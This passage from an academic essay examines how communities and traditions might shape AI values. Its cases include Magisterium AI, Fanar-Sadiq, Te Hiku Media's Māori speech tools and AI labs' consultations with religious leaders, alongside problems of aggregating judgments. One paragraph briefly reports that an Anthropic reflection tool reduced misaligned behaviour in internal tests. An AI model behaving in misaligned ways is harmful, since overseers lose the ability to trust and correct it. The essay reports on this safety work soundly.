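Their comparison is also between a trained model and prompted ones, so some of the gain may come from practice at choosing between options. Training the same model with the community profiles shuffled would show how much of the gain came from the community information. The "communities" in the survey descriptions are labels such as religion, age and income, much like those used to recruit the STELA groups. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), Chuyao Wang reports a related problem with simulated answers to the European Social Survey.

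If the gain is real, it supports the claim that people form their values in communities. But measuring success by how well a model predicts individuals' answers makes the community useful only as evidence about its members, and the model could do well without learning any of the community's norms. For example, a church can teach that lying is wrong even if every member would tell a survey that small lies are fine. A model could predict all of those answers and get a perfect score without having learned what the church teaches.

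## Systems built on a tradition's own texts and authorities

A developer can learn what a church teaches about lying by reading its catechism instead of predicting how its members would answer a survey. Magisterium AI does roughly this, using Catholic Church documents to answer questions. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, builds speech technology from recordings it holds as a guardian for its community. Large AI companies have also begun asking religious leaders how general-purpose chatbots should behave.

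### A Catholic answer engine

Longbeard, a private company founded by the Canadian entrepreneur Matthew Harvey Sanders, launched Magisterium AI in July 2023. The magisterium is the Catholic Church's authority to teach and also the body of its teachings. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?*, Sanders says the system is meant to be faithful to what the Church believes, whereas secular models serve people with many different values.

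The collection of texts behind Magisterium AI has grown quickly. In 2023 it held about 2,580 documents, according to Crux's *New ‘Magisterium AI’ adds ecclesial twist to artificial intelligence*. Religion News Service's *Artificial intelligence program poised to shake up Catholic education, doctrine* reported that the system was then limited to official Church documents. Longbeard has since listed 25,115 magisterial documents on its website. It also lists 4,344 theological and philosophical works by writers such as Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, which users reach through a separate "Scholarly Mode". In 2026 ThePrint put the total at more than 32,000 texts.

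The system mainly retrieves these documents, although some reports say that Longbeard trained it on them. In a retrieval system, software searches the collection for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* reports that when Sanders asked at a public demonstration what the Church says about Islam, the system began its answer by saying that the Church "regards Muslims with esteem" and cited six magisterial documents, with links. According to the show notes for Sanders's interview with The Cognitive Revolution, fine-tuning has not worked for Longbeard's purposes, and the company is training its own models from scratch to make them theologically reliable.

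Retrieval adds texts to a model's input but doesn't change its training. The model's tone, what it emphasizes in a passage and how readily it draws conclusions still come from that training, which for most language models includes the preferences of ordinary annotators. A model trained from scratch on a tradition's own texts would avoid some of this influence. But even if 32,000 documents averaged 10,000 words each, they would total 320 million words, far fewer than the trillions used to train large models. Such a model would probably have to learn much of its language from other texts.

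### Which document counts for more?

Ang (2025) explains in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* that the Catholic Church ranks its own teachings. Doctrines that a pope or a council of bishops has solemnly and definitively defined rank highest, and the Church considers them infallible. Much papal teaching ranks lower and calls for "a religious submission of the intellect and will" without requiring an assent of faith. Statements by a conference of bishops are official but do not bind the whole Church. A theologian's book, however good, is not official Church teaching.

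Software that ranked documents by type, such as "interview" or "council", would misjudge some of them. One user asked Longbeard to exclude remarks that popes make to journalists on planes. Ang replies that a pope could in principle define a doctrine during a flight, if he intended to and the subject was faith or morals. Conversely, the documents of the Second Vatican Council are solemn, but the council did not intend to define doctrines in them.

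Retrieval adds to the difficulty because such systems usually look for passages close in meaning to the question, and the closest passage may have little authority. When a user asked Magisterium AI shortly after the launch why women cannot become priests, it cited a passage attributed to Aquinas that describes women as being in a "state of subjection". Ang calls the answer theologically inadequate and likely to offend, and adds that Aquinas's disciples compiled the part of the book that contains the passage. By May 2025 the developers had corrected the problem, and the system answered the same question using a letter by Pope John Paul II and the Catechism.

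Ang proposes three rules for ranking sources. The first gives priority to recent documents, so the 1983 Code of Canon Law replaces the 1917 Code. The second gives priority to authority, so Aquinas should often outrank lesser theologians who wrote after him. The third is that a system should not repeat Aquinas's wording merely because he remains an authority. Ang offers no formula for resolving conflicts between these rules and describes combining them as a challenge the developers still face.

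In over 4% of the more than 350 responses to Longbeard's feedback form, users also asked for the system to distinguish better between documents. The system also did not always follow direct instructions about sources. When Ang asked about blessings and told it to disregard *Fiducia Supplicans*, a Vatican declaration on the subject, it cited the declaration anyway.

### How well does it represent Catholic teaching?

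Ang tested Magisterium AI with three hard questions and compared its answers with those of other chatbots. One question was how the Catechism's rejection of the death penalty fits with Aquinas's defence of it. Magisterium AI's answer was that doctrine had developed, and that modern societies can protect themselves without executions. Ang found this answer better organised than ChatGPT's but otherwise comparable. ChatGPT, a general-purpose model, could evidently give the standard Catholic explanation without Longbeard's collection.

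The clearest difference came from a question about medieval abbots. Canon law reserves ordination to bishops. 

Three popes in the fifteenth century allowed certain abbots who were not bishops to ordain their monks. ChatGPT answered that major ordinations by such an abbot would be invalid, although the Church has never ruled that the fifteenth-century ones were. Magisterium AI treated them as historical exceptions that popes had permitted. It explained that the exceptions met the needs of monasteries, but it cited only the Code of Canon Law, so a reader could not check that explanation. Ang thought the answer from Google's Gemini, which has no special Catholic collection, was about as good as Magisterium AI's.

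The test was small, with three questions judged by one scholar. Ang also thanks Sanders for access to confidential material from Longbeard. The results suggest that the collection helps more with finding and citing texts than with reasoning about them.

*The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, a November 2025 commentary from Religion News Service, is much more critical. It describes asking Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. The system answered that the Church "definitively teaches" that it cannot ordain them, and relied partly on two recent articles from a conservative academic journal. At the time, Catholics were still discussing the question as part of the Church's synod, a consultation on how it should govern itself. The commentary's main complaint is that the system presented an open question as closed. The commentary also takes a side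 in that discussion by treating it as established that women deacons were sacramentally ordained in the past, but its main complaint doesn't depend on that claim.

The mistake shows a drawback of expanding the collection. Ang favours adding theology and history books because the magisterium has never addressed many of the questions people ask, and in over 6% of the feedback, people agreed that official documents were not enough. But a larger collection contains more opinions, which the system has to distinguish from doctrine. Ranking texts by authority would have demoted the two journal articles that ranking by recency would have promoted.

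### Who checks the answers?

Longbeard has clerical advisers. According to Crux, David Nazar, a Jesuit who was then rector of the Pontifical Oriental Institute in Rome, chaired its scholarly advisory committee. Philip Larrey, a priest and philosopher, says in Boston College's *The Catholic Church and AI* that he sits on Longbeard's advisory board. Users can suggest documents and report mistakes.

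Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* reports that the Vatican has not formally approved Magisterium AI, although the interviewer at Boston College calls it "authorized". Sanders has said that it is no substitute for the Church's authorities. The Church can certify with a *nihil obstat* that a text contains no errors of faith or morals. A censor can read a finished book, but Magisterium AI writes a new answer to each question, and it had processed more than two million prompts by April 2025. The Church could examine the collection or a sample of answers, but it could not approve each answer before someone read it.

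### An Islamic system that branches

Islamic law raises a different problem, because Sunni Islam has several recognised schools of law and no equivalent of the pope to choose between them. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic and English system that sends each question to a specialised tool. One tool looks up verses of the Qur'an and checks that quotations are exact. Another answers legal questions from retrieved sources and cites them. Calculators work out inheritance shares and zakat, the alms that Muslims owe on their wealth. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) lists nine such categories of question, including prayer times and the checking of hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of Muhammad.

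The calculators follow different rules depending on the user's school of law. The Hanafi school, for example, generally requires zakat on gold jewellery that a woman wears, but the other main Sunni schools generally do not. Separate rules keep each school's answer intact. A single pooled score could not do this, because averaging the answers would give a sum that none of the schools prescribes.

This works because the schools have already written down precise rules for such cases. The calculators cover only Sunni law, however, and Shia law divides some inheritances differently. Abbas and colleagues report strong results on public tests of Islamic question answering, but answering a test question correctly is different from issuing a fatwa, a qualified jurist's considered opinion on a particular person's case. A grieving family, for example, may need someone to notice that they have described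 their situation wrongly before anyone calculates their shares.

### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Te Hiku Media is an iwi (tribal) broadcaster and charity in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, described its work in a keynote at a machine learning conference, *What I Learned Driving Around My Aunties* (Jones, 2024). By 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. Te Hiku worked with a local firm, Dragonfly Data Science, to create an automatic transcription tool called Kaituhi (Indigenous Business Review, *Teaching the machines to speak*).

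A speech recognition model learns from recordings paired with transcripts. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Te Hiku first explained the project to elders, asked for their support and invited them to the station to read phrases aloud. It needed the elders' voices partly because their speech resembles the speech in the archive. It also needed children, middle-aged people and second-language learners, so it ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"). In 10 days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, providing more than 300 hours of speech.

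Seven minutes of one person's speech would be almost useless for training a model. In Taylor's terms, the pooled recordings are more like a flood barrier than a choir, because many people contributed to something that each of them can use. The language is the shared good, and Te Hiku manages the recordings as something held for the sake of that language.

### What the licence allows

Te Hiku Media manages its recordings and tools under the Kaitiakitanga licence, whose name means guardianship. Te Hiku's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* directs readers to several versions of the licence for different tools.

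The terms for Rongo, a pronunciation app, make Te Hiku Media the guardian of all data users share through it. Te Hiku may use the data to improve its services and its pronunciation and speech recognition models. Any use must fit the licence's values and *tikanga* (Māori customary practice), and serve the revival, preservation and promotion of the Māori language. These terms are more restrictive than an open-source licence, which would normally let any company reuse the material for profit.

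Te Hiku Media forbids anyone to use its transcription tool, Kaituhi, to build Māori datasets or language-processing models. Another developer therefore may not run its own recordings through Kaituhi and train a competing model on the transcripts. An organisation that uploads recordings remains their guardian and can share them internally as the relevant *tikanga* allows. It also decides on new uses of those recordings, while Te Hiku decides on new uses of the tool and of the speech that people have given to Te Hiku.

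Te Hiku calls the licence a work in progress that will evolve "as we see fit", so it also controls the terms. Taiuru (2021), in *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, proposes five more licences based on Te Hiku's and argues that discussions of Māori data have usually relied on European views of Māori society instead of traditional Māori models of ownership.

The licence binds only people who use data or tools from Te Hiku, so a company that finds Māori speech elsewhere online can train on it without accepting the licence. In an article, Te Hiku called OpenAI's multilingual speech model, Whisper, a case study in colonisation.

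### Control over data and control over values

The Māori case is about a community's control of its data and tools. Te Hiku's speech recogniser transcribes speech and does not give advice or make moral judgements, so its success is no evidence that a language model can learn Māori values. A chatbot that used the recogniser could still give advice that Māori elders would reject.

The case does show that a community institution can ask permission first, collect large amounts of data and restrict its use to stated purposes. The researchers who trained models on eating disorder forums did not report asking permission. A similar licence could cover texts used to train a chatbot and let a guardian withhold them from a model that misrepresents the community. But the guardian would control only the training texts, and would need another arrangement to judge the chatbot's output.

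A speech tool does involve some norms, because a pronunciation app has to treat some pronunciations as correct and a transcription tool has to choose a spelling. Te Hiku's language specialists work with its engineers to trace and fix the speech model's mistakes, so people who know the language apply the language's standards. This is a modest example of what MacIntyre means by a practice with competent judges. But it is easier to settle whether a model recognized a word correctly than whether it gave good advice.

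### Religious advice to AI laboratories

In 2026 Anthropic tried to bring several traditions into the development of a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It does not list the groups, so it is unclear whether any Indigenous body took part.

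Claude's constitution was a main subject of these discussions. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that meetings in late March were meant to help refine it. Mois Navon, a rabbi who attended a meeting in April, said that the company wanted feedback on it, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values*. The Cosmos Institute reports that some participants received bound copies, and that several thought the constitution had been made to look like scripture. People from religious traditions were commenting on a company's text in these discussions, whereas Magisterium AI starts with a tradition's own texts, on which a company then comments.

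Anthropic says it hopes the conversations will inform the constitution, but it reports no change to the text in its post. The one concrete result it describes is an experiment that followed a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, where participants discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its own ethical commitments. When Anthropic built the tool into the model's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. The company gives no figures and does not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect.

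The experiment may prove useful, but it borrowed an idea about how people stay good without adopting any tradition's view of what is good. The reminder also leaves out much of what a mentor does, such as noticing that a person's commitments are themselves mistaken. The tool returns commitments that Anthropic wrote or trained into the model.

Anthropic says it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview, and wants it to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar ambition in more atomist terms when he said ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* (2026) quotes him alongside scholars who doubt that religions can be combined this way. Paolo Carozza, a member of Meta's Oversight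 Board, warns that combining traditions in an AI system could make them all alike, whereas traditions that meet in ordinary life change through their own members.

OpenAI has consulted religious leaders too. It and Anthropic attended a "Faith-AI Covenant" meeting in New York in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*. The organisers wanted shared ethical standards and planned further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Rumman Chowdhury, who tests AI systems for harm, called such talks "at best a distraction" from questions about regulation and power. That criticism is hard to dismiss while the companies decide whom to invite and what to do with the advice.

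### The four questions

| Question | Magisterium AI | Te Hiku Media |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the input? | Popes, councils, bishops and theologians, through texts that Longbeard selects | Elders and other speakers, under a tribal broadcaster's guardianship |
| In what form? | Published documents, often with reasons | Recorded speech, plus licence terms that state permitted purposes |
| Whose judgement counts for more? | The Church ranks its teachers, but the software applies that ranking imperfectly | Te Hiku decides by *tikanga*, and sought the elders' support first |
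| Who can revise the result? | The Church revises its teaching; Longbeard revises the collection and the system | Te Hiku revises its tools and licence; uploaders control their own data |

The two cases do better on the third question than the public votes on chatbot rules, because neither assumes that every opinion should count equally. But both rely on a level of organisation that many communities lack. The Catholic Church has an official hierarchy and centuries of documents, and Te Hiku has run a broadcasting service for over 30 years, according to its own article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*.

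The method may also fit some religions badly. The anthropologist Webb Keane told The Korea Times that treating religion as a rule book is particularly associated with scriptural religions such as Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A system that needs a canon and a list of recognised authorities would suit those religions best. It could misrepresent a tradition whose members learn mostly through ritual, or one that outsiders first defined as a single religion, which the scholar Tomoko Masuzawa argues happened with Hinduism and Buddhism.

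### A record needs readers

A tradition's texts record what its members have said, but living people decide what those texts mean now and correct earlier readings. When the Catholic Church changed its teaching on the death penalty, it revised the Catechism. A retrieval system can easily reflect that change if its developers replace the old paragraph. The question about women deacons was harder because no authority had given a final answer. The system needed to treat the question as open, but the documents it retrieved could easily suggest it was settled.

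Defenders of Magisterium AI could rightly reply that Catholics have always learned from books, and that a catechism also reduces a long argument to short answers. But a catechism is the same for every reader and its authors answer to the Church, so other Catholics can discuss a doubtful sentence in public. Magisterium AI writes each answer privately for one person, so a mistake may go unnoticed unless that person knows enough to question it.

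New cases raise the same difficulty. Ang found that the system could advise in detail on whether a Catholic should watch *Titanic* or *Game of Thrones*. Its advice on *Conclave*, a 2024 film, was vaguer and relied largely on web searches. An experienced priest could watch the film and apply what he already knew, and he might also ask why this person wanted to see it.

Within three weeks of the launch, Sanders noticed users bringing personal moral questions of this kind to what he had designed as a research tool, according to a 2026 Forbes article. Longbeard now plans to release its own model, Ephrem, in 2027, to suggest prayers, readings and habits that fit a user's situation. Sanders argues that no priest could memorise the whole database. But people go to a priest for more than information, and a priest who knows someone can tell when a correct teaching is the wrong thing to emphasise.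 In its 2025 note on AI, which Ang summarises, the Vatican warns that students may come to see teachers as sources of information instead of mentors.

Magisterium AI can also affect the tradition it describes. Catholic Stand says that clergy use it to prepare homilies. If enough of them read in its answers that an open question is closed, their congregations will hear the same, and some of their members may later take part in the Church's discussions.

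Fanar-Sadiq's branching suggests a partial remedy. Magisterium AI could present the main positions on a disputed question separately and state the authority of each source, without choosing between them. Someone would still have to decide when the Church had settled a question, and Longbeard's staff have no authority to do that.

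## Whether these methods do more than add up individual answers

Magisterium AI and Te Hiku Media start from institutions with their own authorities, whereas most of the earlier projects start from people who never meet. The table compares the main projects on the four questions from the first section.

| Project | Who gives the input? | In what form? | Whose judgement counts for more? | Who can revise the result? |
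|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans, each alone | Proposed rules, and votes on single rules | Nobody's by design, though a vote in the smaller opinion group weighs more | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, each alone | Rankings of four answers, with written reasons | Nobody's among the participants | OpenAI |
| STELA | 44 Americans in small groups | Discussion, which researchers turn into rules | Nobody's among the participants | The researchers |
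| Chain of Alignment | Two samples of about 300 Americans, and seven experts | Votes on objectives, and expert judgements about rules | The experts', but only about means | The researchers |
| Moral graph | 500 Americans, each with a chatbot | Values cards, and verdicts on which value is wiser | Nobody's in advance | Participants edit their own cards; the researchers control the graph |
| Density-guided training | Members of online communities, responding to one another | Upvotes, replies and shares | In effect, that of people who post often | Members, if they change their habits and the developer retrains the model |
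| Models of military bloggers | Bloggers, through public posts | Posts, or a one-sentence description of the bloggers | Nobody's; every post counts equally in the community's mix of responses | The researchers |
| Magisterium AI | Popes, councils, bishops and theologians | Documents, often with reasons | The Church's ranked teachers, though the software applies the ranking imperfectly | The Church revises its teaching; Longbeard revises the system |
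| Fanar-Sadiq | Muslim jurists, through texts | Sources and precise legal rules | Each school's jurists, within that school | The developers |
| Te Hiku Media | Elders and other Māori speakers | Recorded speech, and licence terms | Te Hiku, by Māori custom | Te Hiku; uploaders control their own recordings |

In every project, a developer or research team decides what to collect and how to combine it, and usually only that team can change the result. Te Hiku Media is the only developer that is itself the community's institution.

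The projects differ most on whose judgement counts for more. Researchers who surveyed strangers had no obvious grounds for ranking them, since they shared no standard of good judgement. Developers who started from religious texts took their ranking from the people who wrote and interpreted those texts.

### What "atomised" could mean

A communitarian who calls one of these methods atomist could mean that people answer alone, that the method separates statements from the reasons and practices that give them meaning, or that it counts every answer equally regardless of the speaker's standing in the community. A method can have one of these faults without the others.

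People answered alone in Collective Constitutional AI, OpenAI's survey and the moral graph interviews. STELA's participants talked together, and members of online communities respond to one another for years. Answering alone is probably the least serious of the three faults, because it matters mainly when people have had no chance to hear from others first. A voter alone in a polling booth may have argued about the question for weeks, and privacy can make an answer more honest. STELA allowed both discussion and privacy, because participants talked about each conversation and then rated it anonymously.

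More often, a method separates statements from their reasons. A vote on Polis doesn't include a reason. Density-guided training compares replies to similar posts, so it keeps some of the context, but it doesn't record why members liked a reply. In STELA, Bergman and colleagues kept quotations of participants' reasons and showed them to the expert reviewers. Training a model only on the 38 rules would leave those quotations out. The moral graph does better, since each arrow comes with a story about why one value improves on another, although GPT-4 wrote the stories. Even a tradition's own texts can lose their context. Magisterium AI's early answer about women priests used a passage attributed to Aquinas without the later teaching that Catholics would read alongside it.

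The clearest difference between the public consultations and the religious systems is that the consultations count everyone equally. Klingefjord and colleagues make a good argument for this, that choosing experts in advance "prevents new expertise from being recognized". A parent with no qualifications may know something about difficult children that no psychologist on the panel knows. But this argument only applies to experts chosen before anyone has spoken, and a tradition can also promote people who turn out to judge well. Density-guided training gives more weight to people who post more, but few communities would accept that as a measure of wisdom.

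Collective Constitutional AI is open to all three charges. Magisterium AI and Fanar-Sadiq largely avoid the charges that people answer alone and that every answer counts equally, but any system that retrieves short passages can lose the reasoning around them.

### Three elders and an online shop

When a group votes on separate statements, its majority judgments can contradict each other. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, begin with a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable if he had a valid contract and broke it. Most of the judges may find that the contract was valid, and most may find that he broke it, while most also find that he is not liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

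It can arise in a religious community too. Suppose a member asks three elders whether she must close her online shop, which takes orders automatically, on the day of rest. The elders agree that she must close it if their sacred text forbids trading on that day and automatic orders count as trading, and that otherwise she may leave it open.

| | Does the text forbid trading? | Are automatic orders trading? | Must the shop close? |
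|---|---|---|---|
| Elder A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elder B | Yes | No | No |
| Elder C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers contradict one another even though each elder's own answers are consistent. A chatbot that learned these answers would tell the woman that the text forbids trading, that her shop trades, and that she may leave it open, which is a combination none of the elders believes.

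The elders could vote only on whether the shop must close. That avoids the contradiction but hides that B and C would let the shop open for incompatible reasons. Suppose another member wants to run a market stall on the day of rest, which everyone agrees is trading. A and B would forbid it, so the stall must close. Nobody could have predicted this from the vote on the shop, and a model trained on that vote might well predict that the elders don't object to selling.

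Matching how often members give each answer doesn't solve the problem either. In their study of military bloggers, Gerard and colleagues define a community's stance as a set of probabilities over a fixed list of responses, such as disputing a claim or demanding evidence. A model could match the elders' rates on each question by saying yes two-thirds of the time to the questions about the text and automatic orders, and one-third of the time to the question about closing. But if it answered each question independently, about 48% of its sets of answers (13 in 27) would be inconsistent. Gerard and colleagues also checked whether a model gave the same kind of response when they repeated a prompt, which is useful but doesn't show whether the model's answers to different questions are consistent with each other.

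### Why a better voting rule is not enough

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that accept any combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all people alike and treat all questions alike, so that the group's answer to a question depends only on the votes on that question. No such rule can guarantee that the group's answers will be complete and consistent and will include everything that follows from them.

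Combined answers can also be inconsistent when people give numbers instead of yes or no. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the average output per worker times the average number of workers gives 3,090 billion euros, while the average estimate of total output is about 3,016 billion. They also prove a general impossibility result for judgements of this kind, under slightly different conditions.

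A group therefore has to give something up. The elders could vote on the text and on automatic orders, then accept what follows from those votes, which is that the shop must close. List and Pettit warn that this works only if people agree on which questions come first. An elder might be surer that a harmless shop is allowed than of any reading of the text, and might reason backwards from there.

The elders could also let a presiding elder decide when their votes conflict, subject to appeal. This gives up equal treatment of people, a principle many traditions never accepted. Or they could talk until they differed only in how strict they were. If they could then line up from strictest to most lenient so that, on every question, all the yes votes were on one side and all the no votes on the other, the majority's answers would match those of the elder in the middle and would therefore be consistent.

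Another option is to require more support for each answer. If each of three answers needs support from more than two-thirds of a group, at least one person must support all three. That person's answers are consistent, so the group's must be too.

Collective Constitutional AI set a high threshold, although for other reasons. With the group sizes Huang and colleagues give, a rule needed support from at least 82% of participants to pass. If everyone had voted on every rule, this threshold would have prevented contradictions among any five linked rules, because at least 10% of participants would have supported all five. But most participants saw only a small share of the rules, and the final list has 75 principles, so the threshold doesn't guarantee that the whole list is free of contradictions.

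A high threshold also leaves gaps. If 82% of people accept each of two rules on the list, as few as 64% may accept both, so a conclusion that follows from the two together could miss the cutoff. Klingefjord and colleagues accept gaps too. When they cannot resolve a conflict between values, which happens about 4% of the time, they leave it out of the moral graph and let the model use its own discretion.

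Chain of Alignment comes closest to voting on premises, because the public votes only on objectives, and the weight of each rule follows from the experts' judgements.

But keeping the connections between judgements makes dishonest voting more useful. Elder B believes that the shop may open. If the group votes on the premises, it will decide against him, but he can reverse the decision by pretending to think that the text allows trading, because a majority would then reject the premise that the text forbids it. Dietrich and List prove that a rule that accepts every consistent set of judgements can rule out such manipulation only if it decides each question from the votes on that question alone, which is the condition that caused the original problem. A method that keeps a group's reasoning therefore needs some other protection against false votes. Elders have one if they must defend their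 readings to colleagues who know the text, but anonymous online participants lack it because they never have to defend their votes.

### When a model has to combine the rules

Most rules for chatbots don't form arguments like the elders'. "Be kind" and "be honest" are compatible, but a chatbot sometimes has to put one ahead of the other. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a constitution as a list whose principles someone must still combine into a single decision. Developers often leave this to a language model, which then supplies the missing priorities and trade-offs.

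The paper also suggests a way to measure how much a list of principles leaves undecided. Researchers keep the principles the same but change the rule for combining them, for example by going with the majority of the principles or by following the applicable principle that has most accurately predicted people's choices. The more often the resulting decisions differ, the more the list leaves undecided. The test would suit the public's 75 principles, which have no order of priority.

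The model has even more to decide when principles are vague. Konya and colleagues point out that applying a vague principle can require moral judgment, so the public loses some of its power to set norms. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) proposes that participants also consider concrete cases and discuss what makes one case like another. The elders would then have to say whether an automatic shop is more like a market stall or a field that grows while its owner rests. A model could learn more from that answer than from a vote on whether the community values rest.

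Caputo argues that models need meta-principles for balancing values. These would help, but if people voted on each one separately, the same problem would arise again. His claim that the collective constitution left out the smaller opinion group's values is only partly right, since every rule also needed that group's support.

### Individual votes and shared reasoning

None of this shows that taking input from individuals makes a method atomist. When the elders vote on the premises and accept what follows, each elder still votes individually, and the votes count equally. But the elders can now explain their decision to the shop owner and apply the same reasoning to the market stall. Whether a method is atomist depends on whether its procedure keeps the relations between judgements, such as which ones support others and which give way in a conflict.

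In another example from List and Pettit, three workers at a company they own are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each point has a majority of two to one, so if the group votes on each point separately and follows the results, it makes a sacrifice that none of its members supports. Only individual judgements went into this decision, but it can hardly be the sum of the workers' opinions about the sacrifice.

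The example should also make communitarians cautious. The workers might reasonably refuse to be bound by a conclusion they all reject, and their procedure doesn't require a shared way of life, so a committee of strangers could use it too. Keeping the relations between judgements answers the charge that a method cuts statements off from their reasons, but it doesn't turn the participants into a community or show that they hold any good in common.

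Traditions also have to stay consistent over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and it can't treat the question as new because its earlier promises are on record. A tradition is in this position for centuries. If the elders now allow automatic orders, they may have to explain why earlier elders forbade a shopkeeper to leave a box for coins. A developer who retrains a model on a fresh survey has no duty to explain why the new answers differ from the old.

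### Can a tradition speak except through persons?

An individualist can reply that a tradition is expressed only through individual people. Particular popes, bishops and jurists wrote the texts that Magisterium AI and Fanar-Sadiq draw on, and the bishops at the Second Vatican Council voted on its documents. Te Hiku Media acts through its staff. On this view, every method has to collect what people say, and a developer who ranks sources by authority is giving some people's opinions more weight. Anyone who denies this seems committed to the mysterious collective mind that Taylor himself rejected. The individualist view also has a practical advantage, because when someone says that "the tradition forbids it", other people know whom to question.

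The communitarian can agree that only persons speak, but they can speak as members or office-holders as well as for themselves. Suppose the shop owner is Elder A's niece and badly needs the money. He wants her to keep the shop open, but as an elder he rules that she must close it. Both answers are sincere. A researcher will miss his ruling if she asks what he would prefer, and will misunderstand him if she records the ruling as his preference.

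The bishops at the council also voted as bishops. A poll of the same men's personal views would not have produced a document of the Church, even if their answers had matched their votes. List and Pettit likewise mention a church that "has to give an account of itself in the public forum" as an example of a group that needs common principles. Its representatives have to answer for what the church has said before, including things they would not have said themselves.

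The individualist could reasonably suggest asking the elder both questions and recording both answers, and the communitarian point is compatible with individual interviews. But while Elder A has the last word on what he wants for his niece, another elder can correct him on what the text forbids by showing him a passage he has overlooked. Giving his ruling ten times the weight of a newcomer's answer would still treat it as a fact about him, when it is a claim about the text that could be wrong. The input does come from individuals, but that doesn't settle what it is about or what would make it correct.

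### Recording the capacity in which someone speaks

To record this difference, a method would have to ask people in what capacity they are answering and keep their reply with their reasons. A record of Elder A's answer might look like this:

| Item | Elder A's answer |
|---|---|
| Capacity | As an elder of this congregation |
| Ruling | The shop must close on the day of rest |
| Reasons | The text forbids trading, and automatic orders are trading |
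| Sources | The passage he relies on, and any earlier ruling |
| Personal wish | He would like his niece to keep it open |
| Standing | One of three elders who decide such questions here |
| Status | Disputed by two elders, who give different reasons |

The public consultations recorded much less than this. STELA recruited people as members of groups, but it used samples to ask them what they found appropriate, and their groups had no offices or rulings to refer to. An annotator choosing between two answers cannot record most of these items. Gerard and Volkova say that acceptance shows how a community applies its norms in practice and should not count as endorsement. An upvote may come from a moderator upholding a rule or from a visitor who liked a joke.

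Such records would not be enough if the model ignored them. Magisterium AI's documents already have authors, dates and ranks, but it still cited a Vatican declaration that Ang had told it to disregard. Researchers could test whether a model uses the reasons by changing one of them. Suppose the elders vote on each premise, and later agree that automatic orders are not trading. The model should then allow the shop to open but still forbid the market stall, because nobody has changed their mind about the text. If it began to allow both, it would have learned that the elders had become more lenient, but not their reasoning.

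A record like this would also have suited the Christian woman's answer in the moral graph interview, which was neither a private taste nor a ruling by her church. The researchers could have recorded it as one member's reading of a text, for other members to check against that text and dispute.

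## Who speaks for a community, and what becomes of its dissenters

A record that Elder A speaks for his congregation is useful only if somebody has decided who belongs to the congregation and who its elders are. These decisions matter more when a developer defers more to the community, and outsiders often make them. A recruitment company found the participants for the STELA groups, Konya and colleagues chose which parts of the population could block an objective, and *SafeWorld* mostly defined communities by national borders.

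Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, complains that communitarians are often vague about what a community is and what should happen when the claims of a smaller and a larger community conflict. Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, describes society as many overlapping groups that grow and shrink with their members' loyalty. An African American woman, for example, fitted two of the groups in the STELA study, but the study counted each participant in only one.

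Suppose a small denomination has three congregations of 100 members. In the first, 80 members want women to lead prayers, as do 30 in each of the others. A model tuned to the first congregation would support women leading prayers. A model tuned to the whole denomination would oppose it, because only 140 of the 300 members are in favour. A woman in the first congregation who wants women to lead prayers would therefore be in the majority or a dissenter depending on which of the two groups the developer treats as the community.

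Many traditions have rules of membership, such as baptism or descent, and a developer could follow those. But members argue about these rules too, and someone the leaders have expelled may still consider herself a member.

### Minorities within minorities

By the 1990s, liberal philosophers were debating whether cultural minorities should have special rights, such as public money for their schools or exemptions from some laws. Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued that defenders of these rights overlooked family life and differences of power within the groups. Religious and cultural minorities often care most about controlling marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, so deferring to a group on these subjects affects its women and girls much more than its men. A rule against formal discrimination doesn't solve this, because a family can still choose a daughter's husband even if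 it allows her every legal right.

Okin's main example is Israel's Ultra-Orthodox schools. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Moshe Halbertal had defended state support for them as a way of protecting each member's identity. The boys study the Torah and learn almost no secular subjects. The girls get a broader education, but it prepares them to support their husbands' study and bring up children. Okin asks what this protection offers a boy with a gift for music, or a girl who longs to study the Torah herself.

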